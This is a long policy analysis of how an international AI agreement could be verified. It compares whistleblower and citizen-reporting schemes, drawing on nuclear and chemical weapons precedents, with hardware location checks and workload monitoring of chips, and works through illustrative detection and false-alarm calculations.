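Across the six countries, 84 percent of scientists and engineers said they would report a violation, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. Rotblat concluded that scientists and engineers were the key group for citizen reporting, since they would also be the most likely to recognise a secret weapons project.

The 84 percent comes from only 51 people, about 43 of whom said yes. With so few, the true figure could easily be anywhere between about 74 and 94 percent. The comparison also combines countries with very different results. If most of the 51 were Americans, the fair comparison would be with the American figure of 80 percent, and the gap would shrink to four points. The poll is therefore weak evidence that scientists are more willing to report than other people, though it gives no sign that they are less willing.

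Rotblat also says in his summary that men and women gave the same answers. That is true of the combined figures, which work out at 69 percent of men and 68 percent of women saying they would report, but not of every country. In India, 69 percent of men and 44 percent of women said they would. In Japan, the figures were 79 percent of men and 88 percent of women.

### From an answer to an act

The poll measured what people said they would do in a situation none of them had faced. Evan warned that opinions about new and hypothetical questions are often weakly held, so they may not predict behaviour. Melman replied that even half the stated support would be a powerful obstacle to a secret programme.

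Melman's reply is weaker because a government would not have to recruit at random. It could choose people it trusted and leave out those who seemed likely to talk. The 50 percent of British respondents who said they would report would be little help to inspectors if the project employed none of them.

The third question asks about "someone" making forbidden weapons, and Portnoy points out that it is unclear how many people thought this could mean their own government. Many may have imagined a criminal or a foreign agent. A disarmament treaty would require people to report the state, which is much harder than reporting a criminal.

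The samples also had gaps. The Indian poll covered only two states and Delhi and interviewed few women, while 43 percent of the Japanese respondents were college graduates. All six countries were democracies, and Evan left out the Soviet Union and its allies mainly because pollsters couldn't reach their citizens. Portnoy mentions a similar 1964 survey that also found overwhelming support, but it was in Norway, another democracy.

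### The "Rotblat clause" of 2017

By the 2010s, people often used "societal verification" in a different sense. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* covers commercial satellite images, social media and other large datasets that outside experts can analyse. Such analysis can reveal a new building in the desert without requiring anyone inside to speak, or any change in the law to protect them.

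Mian and his colleagues returned to the original idea in June 2017, while states were negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. They proposed a "Rotblat clause" that would commit each member to pass laws obliging all citizens to report prohibited activities and protecting those who did. They thought insiders would be especially useful for exposing weapons research, which may involve little that a satellite can see. Their main example of why such people need protection was Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician who revealed details of his country's secret weapons programme in 1986 and spent 18 years in prison.

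The proposal had some official backing, since a UN working group had already listed citizen reporting among the measures a disarmament process could include. But the negotiators did not agree to the clause, according to the Princeton report, which gives no reason. They adopted the treaty on July 7 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention (Burroughs 2017, *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*).

The treaty's inspection rules may explain this. APLN's *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (2020), a policy brief from a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, notes that members without nuclear weapons only have to keep the IAEA inspection agreements they already had. The treaty does not require them to accept the "additional protocol", which gives inspectors wider access, although 124 states had done so by the time of the talks. Negotiators would not make this widely used agreement compulsory, so they were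 unlikely to demand a new criminal or civil duty that no country had tried.

The clause would also have had little immediate effect on nuclear weapons, because the duty to report would at first have applied only in countries without them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join the treaty.

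## Can insiders report when their own government is the violator?

No disarmament treaty has yet given citizens a protected way to report their own government, so the best evidence comes from people who exposed secret weapons programmes without protection, and from one man who reported a programme that didn't exist.

### Five disclosures

| Case | Disclosure | Age of the programme | What happened to the source |
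|---|---|---|---|
| Vanunu (Israel, nuclear) | 1986 | About 20 years | 18 years in prison |
| Pasechnik (Soviet Union, biological) | 1989 | About 15 years | Resettled in Britain |
| Mirzayanov (Russia, chemical) | 1991–92 | About 20 years | Arrest and trial, then emigration |
| Natanz (Iran, nuclear) | 2002 | Plant still under construction | Source disputed |
| "Curveball" (Iraq, biological) | From 1999 | No such programme | Asylum in Germany |

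Mordechai Vanunu worked at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona and secretly took 57 photographs there. In September 1986 he gave them to the Sunday Times in London and described a plant that produced about 30 kg of plutonium a year. Experts estimated from his account that Israel had enough plutonium for about 150 weapons. Foreign intelligence agencies already believed that Israel had the bomb, so he mainly revealed the size of the arsenal. Israel had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he did not expose a breach of it.

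Before the newspaper published the story, Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel. He spent more than 11 of his 18 years in prison in solitary confinement, and he still can't leave the country. Security officers at Dimona had questioned him several times about his political views, yet he kept his access and later smuggled in a camera. That suggests a state's surveillance can be less thorough than an informant fears. But a journalist who was helping him sell the story reportedly also offered to help Israeli officials find him, so intermediaries can be a risk too.

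Vladimir Pasechnik ran an institute in Leningrad that was part of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning them, which took effect in 1975. Pasechnik defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in 1989 and described a programme about ten times as large as Western agencies had thought. American and British teams visited Soviet sites in January 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

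Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, but for about 15 years no other insider is known to have told the West nearly as much. If each of 30,000 people had independently had even a 0.1 percent chance of doing so, such a long silence would have been almost impossible. Many workers probably did not know what their work was for, and those who did were under the same pressure to keep quiet.

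Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed the Novichok nerve agents, revealed their existence in the Russian press in 1991 and 1992, while governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The security service arrested him, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1994 after protests at home and abroad. The convention's members didn't add Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals until 2019, after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England. A true report can have little effect for decades if governments don't act on it.

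In August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group credited its own network inside the country. Others have suggested that Israeli intelligence supplied the information, and US agencies may already have known about the site. If either is true, Natanz is weak evidence for insider reporting. *Citizen Monitoring and the Entrenchment of the Nuclear Order* (Al-Sayed, 2024) describes how an American research institute then published satellite images of the site and an analysis that pointed to uranium enrichment, while the IAEA was still trying to get access.

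Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, repeated the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003 as part of the case for war. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had invented them to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

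The three informants who told the truth spoke 15 to 20 years after their programmes began. A large AI training run takes months, so a report that late would be useless. But they had no safe way to report earlier. Vanunu and Pasechnik waited until they were abroad, and Mirzayanov first published as the Soviet Union was falling apart. The record leaves out anyone whose government caught them before they could speak.

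### Surveillance and treason

Bryan Lee, an arms control researcher, argued in WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* (2013) that informants who use social media face the same risk of arrest as other informants. States control the gateways to the internet, and computer scientists have traced supposedly anonymous posts to the people who wrote them.

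Special software may not protect insiders who report on their own government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites Haystack, a program meant to help Iranians get around censorship during the 2009 protests. The US government praised it and licensed its export, but it left users identifiable. Other programs hide their users' identities, but a government that watches the internet closely can see that somebody is running one. Baker and colleagues add that even well-designed tools such as Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from, can't protect somebody whose computer the state has compromised or who is typing in front of a camera.

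Secrecy and treason laws are another obstacle. In the United States, someone entrusted with defence information can get up to ten years in prison for giving it to an unauthorised person if they have reason to believe it could harm the country. Russia's 2012 treason law covers help to an international organisation "directed at harming Russia's security". China's definition of state secrets includes scientific and technological secrets, which could easily cover an undeclared AI training run.

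Largely for these reasons, the Nuclear Threat Initiative left whistleblowers out of its 2014 version of societal verification. It wanted a system that would not depend on "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". It thought informants and their families would probably need asylum or witness protection, which would be extremely difficult to provide. It also saw this need as evidence of how strong the reasons for staying silent were.

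A treaty could require its members to pass laws protecting people who expose their own government's violations. Governments would find this much harder to accept than the Chemical Weapons Convention's requirement to criminalize private production of chemical weapons, which most of them want to prevent anyway. A government that breaks the treaty may also break the law protecting insiders.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation in its own right and cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would stop someone from making a protected report. If a government jailed an engineer for talking to inspectors, other members could act on the jailing even if they couldn't confirm what the engineer had said. The rule would be easy to evade, though, because the government could charge the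 engineer with an unrelated crime, such as tax fraud.

Classified information is a bigger gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative would exclude disclosures of it from whistleblower protection. It expects any attempt to protect them to fail, because governments have a legitimate interest in keeping some military secrets. In an AI agreement, this exception could defeat the purpose of the protection, because a government could classify a training run it wanted to hide, and everyone who worked on it would lose their protection. A narrower rule might work better, such as one that let an engineer tell inspectors that an undeclared run exists and where it is, but not what the model can do.

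### Small teams and ignorant ones

A government can also limit what insiders can report by choosing loyal people and telling each of them as little as possible. Even people who recognise a secret nuclear programme may not know whom they can safely tell, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in its description of Citizen Sensor, a reporting website.

Baker and colleagues argue that people who don't know they are part of a violation may still know something that contradicts what their government has declared. Suppose a technician looks after 4,000 chips that supposedly run weather forecasts. She has no reason to suspect anything until an inspector shows her a declaration that lists only 2,000 chips in the building.

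*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) suggests that an international whistleblower programme could also deter governments from cheating on an AI agreement, by increasing the risk of discovery. A government that takes this risk seriously has to exclude talented people it doesn't trust from a prohibited project and restrict what the others can discuss. This probably slows the project down, even if nobody ever reports it. How much is unclear, because many governments already impose similar restrictions on military research to keep out foreign spies.

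### A duty to inform on others

Several of the early proposals include a legal duty to report, which could become a tool of repression. Under Stalin, Soviet citizens could go to prison for failing to report a "counter-revolutionary" crime. A government could use a treaty's duty to report in the same way, encouraging employees to denounce colleagues who seemed too friendly with foreigners and prosecuting anyone who stayed silent.

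Even if a legal duty to report removed the stigma of informing, as Rotblat hoped, it would still damage trust at work. An AI lab depends on people discussing half-finished ideas and mistakes, and they may do less of that if every colleague is legally required to report anything suspicious.

A duty to report could even reduce the number of reports. Suppose an engineer realises in March that a training run is illegal but does not decide to report it until June. If silence is a crime, her report would also be an admission that she broke the law for three months. An amnesty for late reports would fix this particular problem.

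Most of the modern AI proposals rely on protection and incentives instead. Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing to be private and limited to violations of the agreement. This removes most of the threat to ordinary employees. It also means employees can't say the law required them to speak, though a routine interview with inspectors could give them a similar excuse.

Governments may object to any appeal to their citizens, voluntary or not. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thought Chinese leaders would be unlikely to welcome one, because they worry about domestic stability and prefer to build trust between governments from the top down. It warned that trying to mobilise the Chinese public could worsen relations between governments. An AI agreement would face the same objection. A programme limited to specialists sent by their own government to meet the inspectors would probably seem less threatening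 than television advertisements asking everybody to report.

### Whose violations would people look for?

Lee and the Nuclear Threat Initiative both preferred to rely more on outside experts who analyse public data. This avoids most of the danger to informants, but it is less useful for monitoring AI because a satellite image can show a new data centre without revealing what its chips compute.

Societal verification also raises a question of fairness. Al-Sayed (2022), in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, argues that states have been able to use it to serve American and Western interests, and that it does little to reduce nuclear danger. The Princeton workshop report she co-wrote, *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, describes how this can happen. Most of the analysts, money and satellite companies are in the United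 States and Western Europe. The analysts tend to study countries that Western governments already suspect, and their findings then seem to justify further suspicion.

A finding can be true despite this criticism. Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, for example. But the criticism matters for a treaty, because a country that expects to be the only one under scrutiny has little reason to join. An agreement between the United States and China could address the problem by applying the same procedure to both countries, giving engineers in California and Beijing the same opportunity to report.

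If an intelligence agency runs the programme and recruits the informants, the accused government can reasonably call it espionage. A neutral body would be easier to trust, but Baker and colleagues point out that it might take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence capabilities. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

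### False reports

A reporting system would attract mistakes, grudges and hoaxes. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, for example, people online identified several innocent men as suspects. Rotblat also saw that a government planning a violation might flood the system with false reports to discredit it.

Suppose an inspectorate receives 1,000 reports a year, of which five are true. Its staff screen the reports before sending anyone to a site, and they pass on four of the five true reports and 5 percent of the false ones, or about 50. Roughly one inspection in 14 then finds a violation. If a government adds 9,000 fake reports of the same quality, the inspectorate makes about 500 fruitless visits to find the same four violations, and only about one inspection in 126 finds a violation.

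A rival can also plant a report to get inspectors into a competitor's most sensitive laboratory, or to create an excuse for sanctions or war. Exiles who hope to overthrow their government have a similar motive, as al-Janabi did.

Rotblat wanted the authorities to ignore anonymous reports, check the good faith of named informants before acting, and perhaps punish deliberate lies. Newer proposals for AI accept anonymous reports. The draft superintelligence treaty makes anonymity optional, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends anonymous channels for revealing secret AI projects.

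The newer approach seems better. German intelligence knew Curveball's identity, so a ban on anonymous reports would not have stopped him, though it would have excluded the Singapore tip. Being able to check the claim matters most. *Crowdsourcing the Verification of Nuclear Safeguards* (Aftergood, 2018) summarises a study by Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, on using information from the public to check nuclear facilities. The study found that the IAEA could use such information, though some methods of collecting it are legally or ethically uncertain.

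Punishing false reports could deter honest informants, who may look like liars if inspectors arrive after the chips have gone. Few people would take that chance, especially if a court in the accused country decided who had lied. Instead of punishing people who repeatedly mislead it, the inspectorate could stop listening to them.

Checking a serious claim usually requires visiting the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that no member has ever used this right, and suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches for secret AI work. The judge could reject requests based on a single unsupported report, though waiting for a ruling might give a violator time to move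 the equipment.

### A visit that everyone makes

Baker and colleagues have proposed the most detailed way to protect informants from a hostile state. It works a little like a polling station, where everybody goes in and nobody outside can tell what any one person did.

1. The Verifier secures a building near the Prover's offices.
2. The Prover regularly sends relevant employees there for a short visit, whether or not they have anything to report.
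3. Every visit lasts the same time, so that a long one doesn't give an informant away.
4. The employee checks the Prover's declarations about their own work and says whether they are accurate.
5. The employee answers questions from an agreed list and can report a violation.
6. If the Verifier confirms the report independently, the employee can receive a reward. The programme could also offer asylum.

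Meeting in person avoids the risk of a compromised computer or a monitored internet connection. It also makes the system much harder to flood. If 1,000 employees each visit twice a year, they can make at most 2,000 reports a year, and the Verifier can question each of them about the details. The Verifier knows who they are, so it can check their good faith, as Rotblat wanted, but their government doesn't know who reported.

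For the checks in step 4, the Prover could put its declarations on a single computer. A representative from each side would be in the room, but only the employee could see the screen, so neither representative could see how the employee reacted to a particular page. The Prover's representative could make sure nobody copied the files. The Verifier would take only a hash, the short code described earlier, to confirm that these declarations matched the ones it had received elsewhere.

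The limits on the conversation protect trade secrets. An engineer could say that a training run used three times the declared number of chips and name the building, but could not hand over the model, its training data or its code. Both sides would also agree on what the Verifier may ask, so the Prover could learn from its own employees whether an inspector had pressed them for confidential information.

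That last safeguard has a drawback. If a company may ask its employees what the inspectors asked, a security service can ask them what they answered. An employee could lie, since nobody outside the room would know what was said. But the service might order employees to record their visits with hidden microphones. The Verifier would therefore have to search everyone on the way in, and the agreement should forbid asking employees what they answered.

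Equal visits also can't hide an informant when very few people know the secret. If 300 employees visit in a month and inspectors then go straight to a locked basement that only six of them knew about, the government has six suspects. The Verifier could inspect several other places on the same day, or wait for another source that would explain its interest in the basement, but waiting lets the violation continue longer.

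### Interviews with staff

The same visits could include interviews designed to catch people who are hiding something. Unlike a whistleblower, an interviewee may reveal a violation by accident. If two engineers say they spent March on the same project but describe different work, the Verifier has a reason to investigate. They may have rehearsed their story, but a large group would find it difficult to prepare for every question. Scher and Thiergart recommend holding such interviews in neutral settings and guaranteeing the interviewees' safety.

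Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors could make inspectors' interviews more reliable, but they do not recommend developing the technology because governments could abuse it. A security service could use it to identify an insider who had reported a secret training run.

UN inspectors tried private interviews in Iraq before the 2003 war. The Security Council had given them the right to speak to anyone alone and to take interviewees and their families abroad. On March 7, 2003, chief inspector Hans Blix told the Council that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and only ten had accepted the inspectors' terms. He said it was difficult to ensure inside Iraq that nobody was putting pressure on the interviewees.

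Investigators later found that Iraq had no weapons stockpiles or active production programmes, although the refusals could easily be seen as a sign that it was hiding weapons. People may avoid inspectors because they fear their government, whether or not there is a violation to report. Routine visits would improve on the Iraqi interviews because agreeing to talk would not single anyone out.

### What the suspected state has to accept

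The most useful parts of the design depend on the government that it is supposed to catch.

| Part of the programme | Need for the state's consent |
|---|---|
| Routine visits and interviews | Yes. The state must accept the building and let employees go |
| Checks of declarations | Yes. The Prover must provide the declarations |
| Protection under domestic law | Yes |
| Anonymous reports online | No, but the state can block or monitor them |
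| Financial rewards | No, though receiving one could expose the informant |
| Asylum | No for someone already abroad; usually yes for someone who still has to leave |

Baker and colleagues say that a whistleblower programme could operate without the Prover's cooperation but would lose important features such as the regular interviews. Insiders would then be in a position fairly close to Pasechnik's in 1989, when he had to leave his country before he could report.

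A government that signed the treaty and later stopped sending employees on the visits would at least attract attention. The treaty could make stopping a violation, even if nobody could prove the government was hiding anything. That is a good reason to write the visits into the treaty from the start, while the government may still intend to comply. The Iraqi case suggests that the other members should treat a refusal as grounds for more inspections, not as proof that the government is hiding something.

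Asylum is hard to provide when the insider's government can stop them from leaving. In June 1989, the Chinese astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and his wife took refuge in the US embassy in Beijing, where they stayed for about a year before China let them leave. An engineer who asked for asylum during a visit could be stuck in the Verifier's building in the same way, and everyone would know who had reported. It might be safer for the engineer to go home, say nothing and leave later on an ordinary trip, if the government still allowed such trips.

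*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests extending asylum to a whistleblower's family, because many people would not leave without their children. A government can exploit this by never letting an important engineer and their family travel at the same time. The treaty could let some employees make their visits in a third country and bring their families, but this would be expensive and probably practical only for a few senior people.

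Asylum is also hard to time. If the Verifier grants it before confirming a report, people who want to emigrate have a reason to invent one, but if the Verifier waits, an honest informant may be in prison by the time inspectors reach the site. Temporary protection during the investigation would be a reasonable compromise, though the informant would have to be somewhere the Verifier can protect them.

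### People the Verifier never meets

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that rewards, norms and protection might not overcome a major effort to divide up the work and ensure loyalty. If everyone who knows about the violation is willing to lie, and nobody else sees a declaration that contradicts what they know, the visits reveal nothing.

The Prover could also send the wrong people. A lab with 400 engineers might list 350 and leave out the 50 who work on the secret project. The Verifier could compare the list with publications and social media, test whether the people sent know what their jobs require, and ask whether the number of staff is normal for the work. Employees on the list might also mention a missing colleague. These checks would work fairly well if the 50 had recently left a known lab, but not if a defence ministry had recruited them as students and they had never published anything.

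Large companies employ too many people for the Verifier to interview them all. TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees. If each employee made two half-hour visits a year, the Verifier would need about 50 interview rooms in full-time use for each company. A lab with 500 employees would need one room a quarter of the time. At large companies, the Verifier would have to focus on the most relevant employees, and a violator could try to assign the secret work to someone outside that group.

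Some groups of specialists are small enough that the Verifier could offer nearly every member a regular visit, if their governments agreed. For example, a violator that wants to defeat the security features of AI chips would probably need experts in attacking hardware. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200. China would be harder to cover if much of its expertise were inside the military or security services, where outsiders don't know the researchers' names.

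Electricians, guards, suppliers of cooling equipment and others who may never be on any list of AI staff could also expose a hidden data centre. The state probably watches many of them less closely than its leading engineers, so an anonymous online channel may be safe enough for them. An electrician who notices that a supposed warehouse uses as much power as a small town can send a useful report without understanding AI. But he has to know that somebody wants the information, and a government hiding a data centre would have strong reason to block advertisements for the channel.

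## Which method works against which violator, and do they strengthen each other?

An electrician may know of a data centre whose chips are unregistered, while a location check can reveal that a chip is missing when nobody has noticed. The table below compares tips, ping-based location checks and devices that monitor what chips compute. In the table, "smuggler" means a ring that diverts chips after a sale, and "state" means a government that secretly breaks an AI agreement.

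| | Tips | Location checks | Workload-monitoring devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects: smuggler | Any diversion that somebody notices | Chips that have moved or stopped answering | Almost nothing |
| Detects: state | Any violation, including a hidden data centre | Registered chips that leave their declared site | False declarations and secret jobs in known data centres |
| Speed: smuggler | Days before export at best, as in Operation Gatekeeper | Days or weeks after delivery | – |
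| Speed: state | 15 to 20 years in past cases without protection; perhaps months with regular visits | Days, unless the state has stolen the keys | Seconds to weeks |
| False alarms: smuggler | Mistakes and grudges | Repairs, spares and poor connections | – |
| False alarms: state | Also planted reports | Also outages staged to wear inspectors out | Permitted jobs that look unusual |
| Cost: smuggler | Staff to read tips, and a share of the fine | Probably a few million dollars, plus follow-up visits | – |
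| Cost: state | Interviewers, rewards and asylum | Also more secure chips | Up to one device per chip |
| Readiness: smuggler | Hotline now; rewards need a new law | Now for many chips, but untested at scale | – |
| Readiness: state | Under a year | 2 to 4 years | 2 to 5 years |
| Consent: smuggler | None | The buyer's, which the seller can demand | – |
| Consent: state | Only for some features | Yes | Yes, with physical access |
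| Harm if abused: smuggler | False accusations against honest traders | Customers' locations leak | – |
| Harm if abused: state | Denunciations, or an excuse for intrusive inspections | An enemy learns which sites to attack | Models and data leak; chips shut down if the device can lock them |

The dashes mark cells where the method hardly applies, because a smuggler's customer has no reason to install a monitoring device.

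### Rankings and disputed cells

Researchers who have ranked the methods agree that tips need the least preparation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods by how much more research each one needs. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimate how feasible each method is and how long it would take to design and introduce.

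| Method | Place among ten, Wasil and colleagues | Feasibility, Scher and Thiergart | Time needed, Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | First | High | Under 1 year |
| Location checks | Ninth | High | 2–4 years |
| Monitoring of the chip's work | Tenth | Medium (for FlexHEGs) | 2–5 years |

These rankings measure readiness, not how many violations a method would catch. "High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, and they assume governments are as determined as the United States was after the September 11 attacks.

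The two rankings are also not fully independent. Wasil and colleagues thank the RAND paper's lead author, Mauricio Baker, for the idea of regular meetings with employees, and Scher and Thiergart cite his then-unpublished work on whistleblower programmes.

Researchers agree less about how well tips would work. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Scher's later MIRI paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, compares 28 mechanisms and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. That judgement is informal, and the paper's main precedent for rewarding whistleblowers is the SEC programme, which deals with companies that a government can fine.

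Whether whistleblowing needs the suspected country's consent is also disputed. Wasil and colleagues class it as a method that doesn't. An engineer who reports while on holiday abroad needs no such consent, but the regular visits that Baker and colleagues propose would require it.

Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to four years for location checks assumes a state that might spend billions of dollars on defeating the system. The estimate therefore isn't necessarily out of date, even though Nvidia's monitoring service already covers more than 100,000 chips.

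*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes whistleblowing as minimally invasive and hard to misuse. This seems right for a voluntary, confidential channel, but not for a legal duty to inform on colleagues. Rewards could also strain relations between governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that they may look like paying citizens to defect.

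The cost of monitoring devices depends on how much hidden computing the parties will tolerate. Baker and colleagues think precise measurements might need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per server rack would be much cheaper but would leave a larger margin of error.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, five protect whistleblowers, and four include devices outside the chip that check its work. However, a register can't list chips that nobody has declared or found.

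### Adding a location check to tips

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. If each of *n* people who know about a violation independently reports it with probability *q*, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

In this example, *q* is 0.5 percent and an added location check catches 60 percent of violations. If the check is independent of the tips, a violation goes undetected only when nobody reports it and the check misses it.

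| People who know | Tips alone | Location check alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 78% | 60% | 91% |
| 20 | 10% | 60% | 64% |

The hardware check adds 13 percentage points when 300 people know and 54 when only 20 do. Hardware is therefore most valuable against a small, loyal group, which tips are bad at exposing.

It is fairly reasonable to assume that insider reporting and hardware verification succeed or fail independently against a smuggling ring, because whether a warehouse worker calls BIS has little to do with whether the ring can extract a chip's key. It is a bad assumption for a state, because the same government controls the staff and the machines.

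Suppose there are two equally common kinds of cheating state. In a strict state, the security service frightens everyone into silence and engineers defeat most location checks, so tips catch nothing and the check catches 20 percent of violations. In a lax state, each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting, and the check catches every violation. On average, each person still has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting, and the check still catches 60 percent of violations.

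| With 300 people who know | Tips alone | Location check alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78% | 60% | 91% |
| Strict and lax states | 48% | 60% | 60% |

The tips now add nothing, because they reveal only violations that the check would catch anyway. A Verifier that assumed the two methods were independent would estimate its chance of missing a violation at 9 percent, when it is actually 40 percent.

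Wasil and colleagues compare a set of verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. The Verifier can make that more likely by choosing sources of evidence that the suspected government doesn't control, such as foreign suppliers, former employees who live abroad and landmark servers in neighbouring countries.

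### How many alarms would be false?

As a second example, suppose that 2 percent of a million chips have been diverted, and that 95 percent of the diverted chips and 1 percent of the rest fail a location check.

| | Chips | Fail the check |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| Honest | 980,000 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 28,800 |

About a third of the 28,800 alarms are false, even though the check clears 99 percent of honest chips. If only 0.2 percent of the chips were diverted, the same check would raise 11,880 alarms, and 84 percent of them would be false. So if the check deters smugglers, a larger share of its alarms will be false.

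Ordinary breakdowns would make some chips go silent. Cankaya and colleagues cite public data suggesting one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip operation, or about 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. A million chips would have 480 a day. If each failure kept a chip offline for a week, about 3,400 of the million would be silent at any time from breakdowns alone.

Tips can help investigators decide which alarms to check first. Suppose that, among the chips that failed, BIS has also received tips about the owners of 10 percent of the diverted ones and 1 percent of the others. That gives 1,900 diverted chips and 98 others, so only about 5 percent of the alarms with a tip are false. The improvement would be smaller if the tips and the false alarms had a common cause, for instance if a competitor heard about an outage and reported the company out of spite.

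False alarms are more dangerous under a treaty. If every government complies, all the alarms are false, and each could start a diplomatic dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular site or team more closely, and only then use more intrusive methods. In an extreme case, it could demand that the Prover switch off some of its clusters during the investigation, though this would be expensive. They also propose partial penalties for ambiguous findings, because otherwise a state could commit many small violations, each with a plausible excuse.

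### Do insiders protect the hardware?

Baker and colleagues argue that staff make hardware checks harder to defeat. A state trying to get around a chip's security features needs people to find a weakness, tamper with the chips or slip a compromised design into the factory, and any of them could report it. An interviewee with hardware manufacturing experience told them that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's mask, the pattern used to make its circuits. Such a change needs several approvals, and engineers test the finished chips for anomalies.

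This is a good argument when cheating takes work on every chip. If a technician needs half a day to extract one key, extracting 5,000 would take ten people about a year. The argument is much weaker when a software flaw exposes the keys of a whole chip model, because a handful of trusted specialists could find and use the flaw. The evidence about masks comes from one interviewee describing normal practice, and a government that controls the factory could change the approval process.

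Avoiding one method can also expose a violator to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to do this, so the state may have to hire one whose employees could report the project. A treaty can encourage such reports by protecting people who reveal cheating on the checks themselves. Article X of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* covers reports of "evasion of verification" and false declarations, as well as hidden chips.

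Hardware can in turn help investigators decide whom to question. If a power monitor shows an unexplained training run in one hall on the night of March 14, the Verifier can ask each person who worked there that night what the chips were doing. If chips shipped to a company in Penang never come online, BIS can start by questioning the freight company that delivered them. A power reading could also protect an informant, because inspectors can cite it as their reason for searching a basement.

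No AI agreement exists yet, so nobody has tested either half of this argument under one. Gatekeeper gives some support to the second half, because one of the two insiders helped only after agents made contact.

The methods can also interfere with each other. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward only people who come forward before officials ask, so a freight company clerk might lose the award if a location alarm led investigators to question the clerk first. This could encourage people to report quickly, before the chips miss their first check. But anyone who hesitated would have little financial reason to help afterwards. Congress could allow smaller awards for people who explain an alarm that BIS has already received.

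### Staff counts

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models released in 2023 and 2024. The last two columns use the earlier illustrative figure of 0.5 percent per person.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Chance of a report, core only | Chance of a report, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 35% | 76% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 67% | 93% |
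| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | 97% | 99.8% |

The companies define contributors differently, so the counts don't show that Gemini needed four times as many people as GPT-4. The counts also leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres, and the GPT-4 figure excludes people at Microsoft, which helped with the infrastructure. On the other hand, unlike a secret project, these companies had no reason to keep their teams small.

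### What automation changes

AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects them to do a substantial share, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Once AI can do the research, a violator needs only chips, but until then it also needs experts, who are scarce. The paper puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands.

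If automation reduced a secret team from 300 people to 20, the chance of a report in the first illustration would fall from 78 to 10 percent. The published counts probably overstate how many researchers it would take to build a similar model in secret today. They are a weaker guide to how many people AI companies will employ, because a company can also use automation to do more research with the same staff.

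Some people would still have to know about the project. Baker and colleagues mention its leaders, the people who supervise the AI systems, and those who build and maintain the data centres. Electricians and suppliers may become relatively more important as informants.

A violator could also divide its chips among many small sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. A data centre with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling looks like any other building's. Smaller sites also employ fewer people.

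But using more sites can require more accomplices. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a training run of 10²⁶ operations across about 130 small hidden sites. If the sites are close together, one technician might look after them all, but the sites would add as much demand as thousands of households to one part of the electricity grid. Spreading them out makes the power use harder to notice but requires more technicians.

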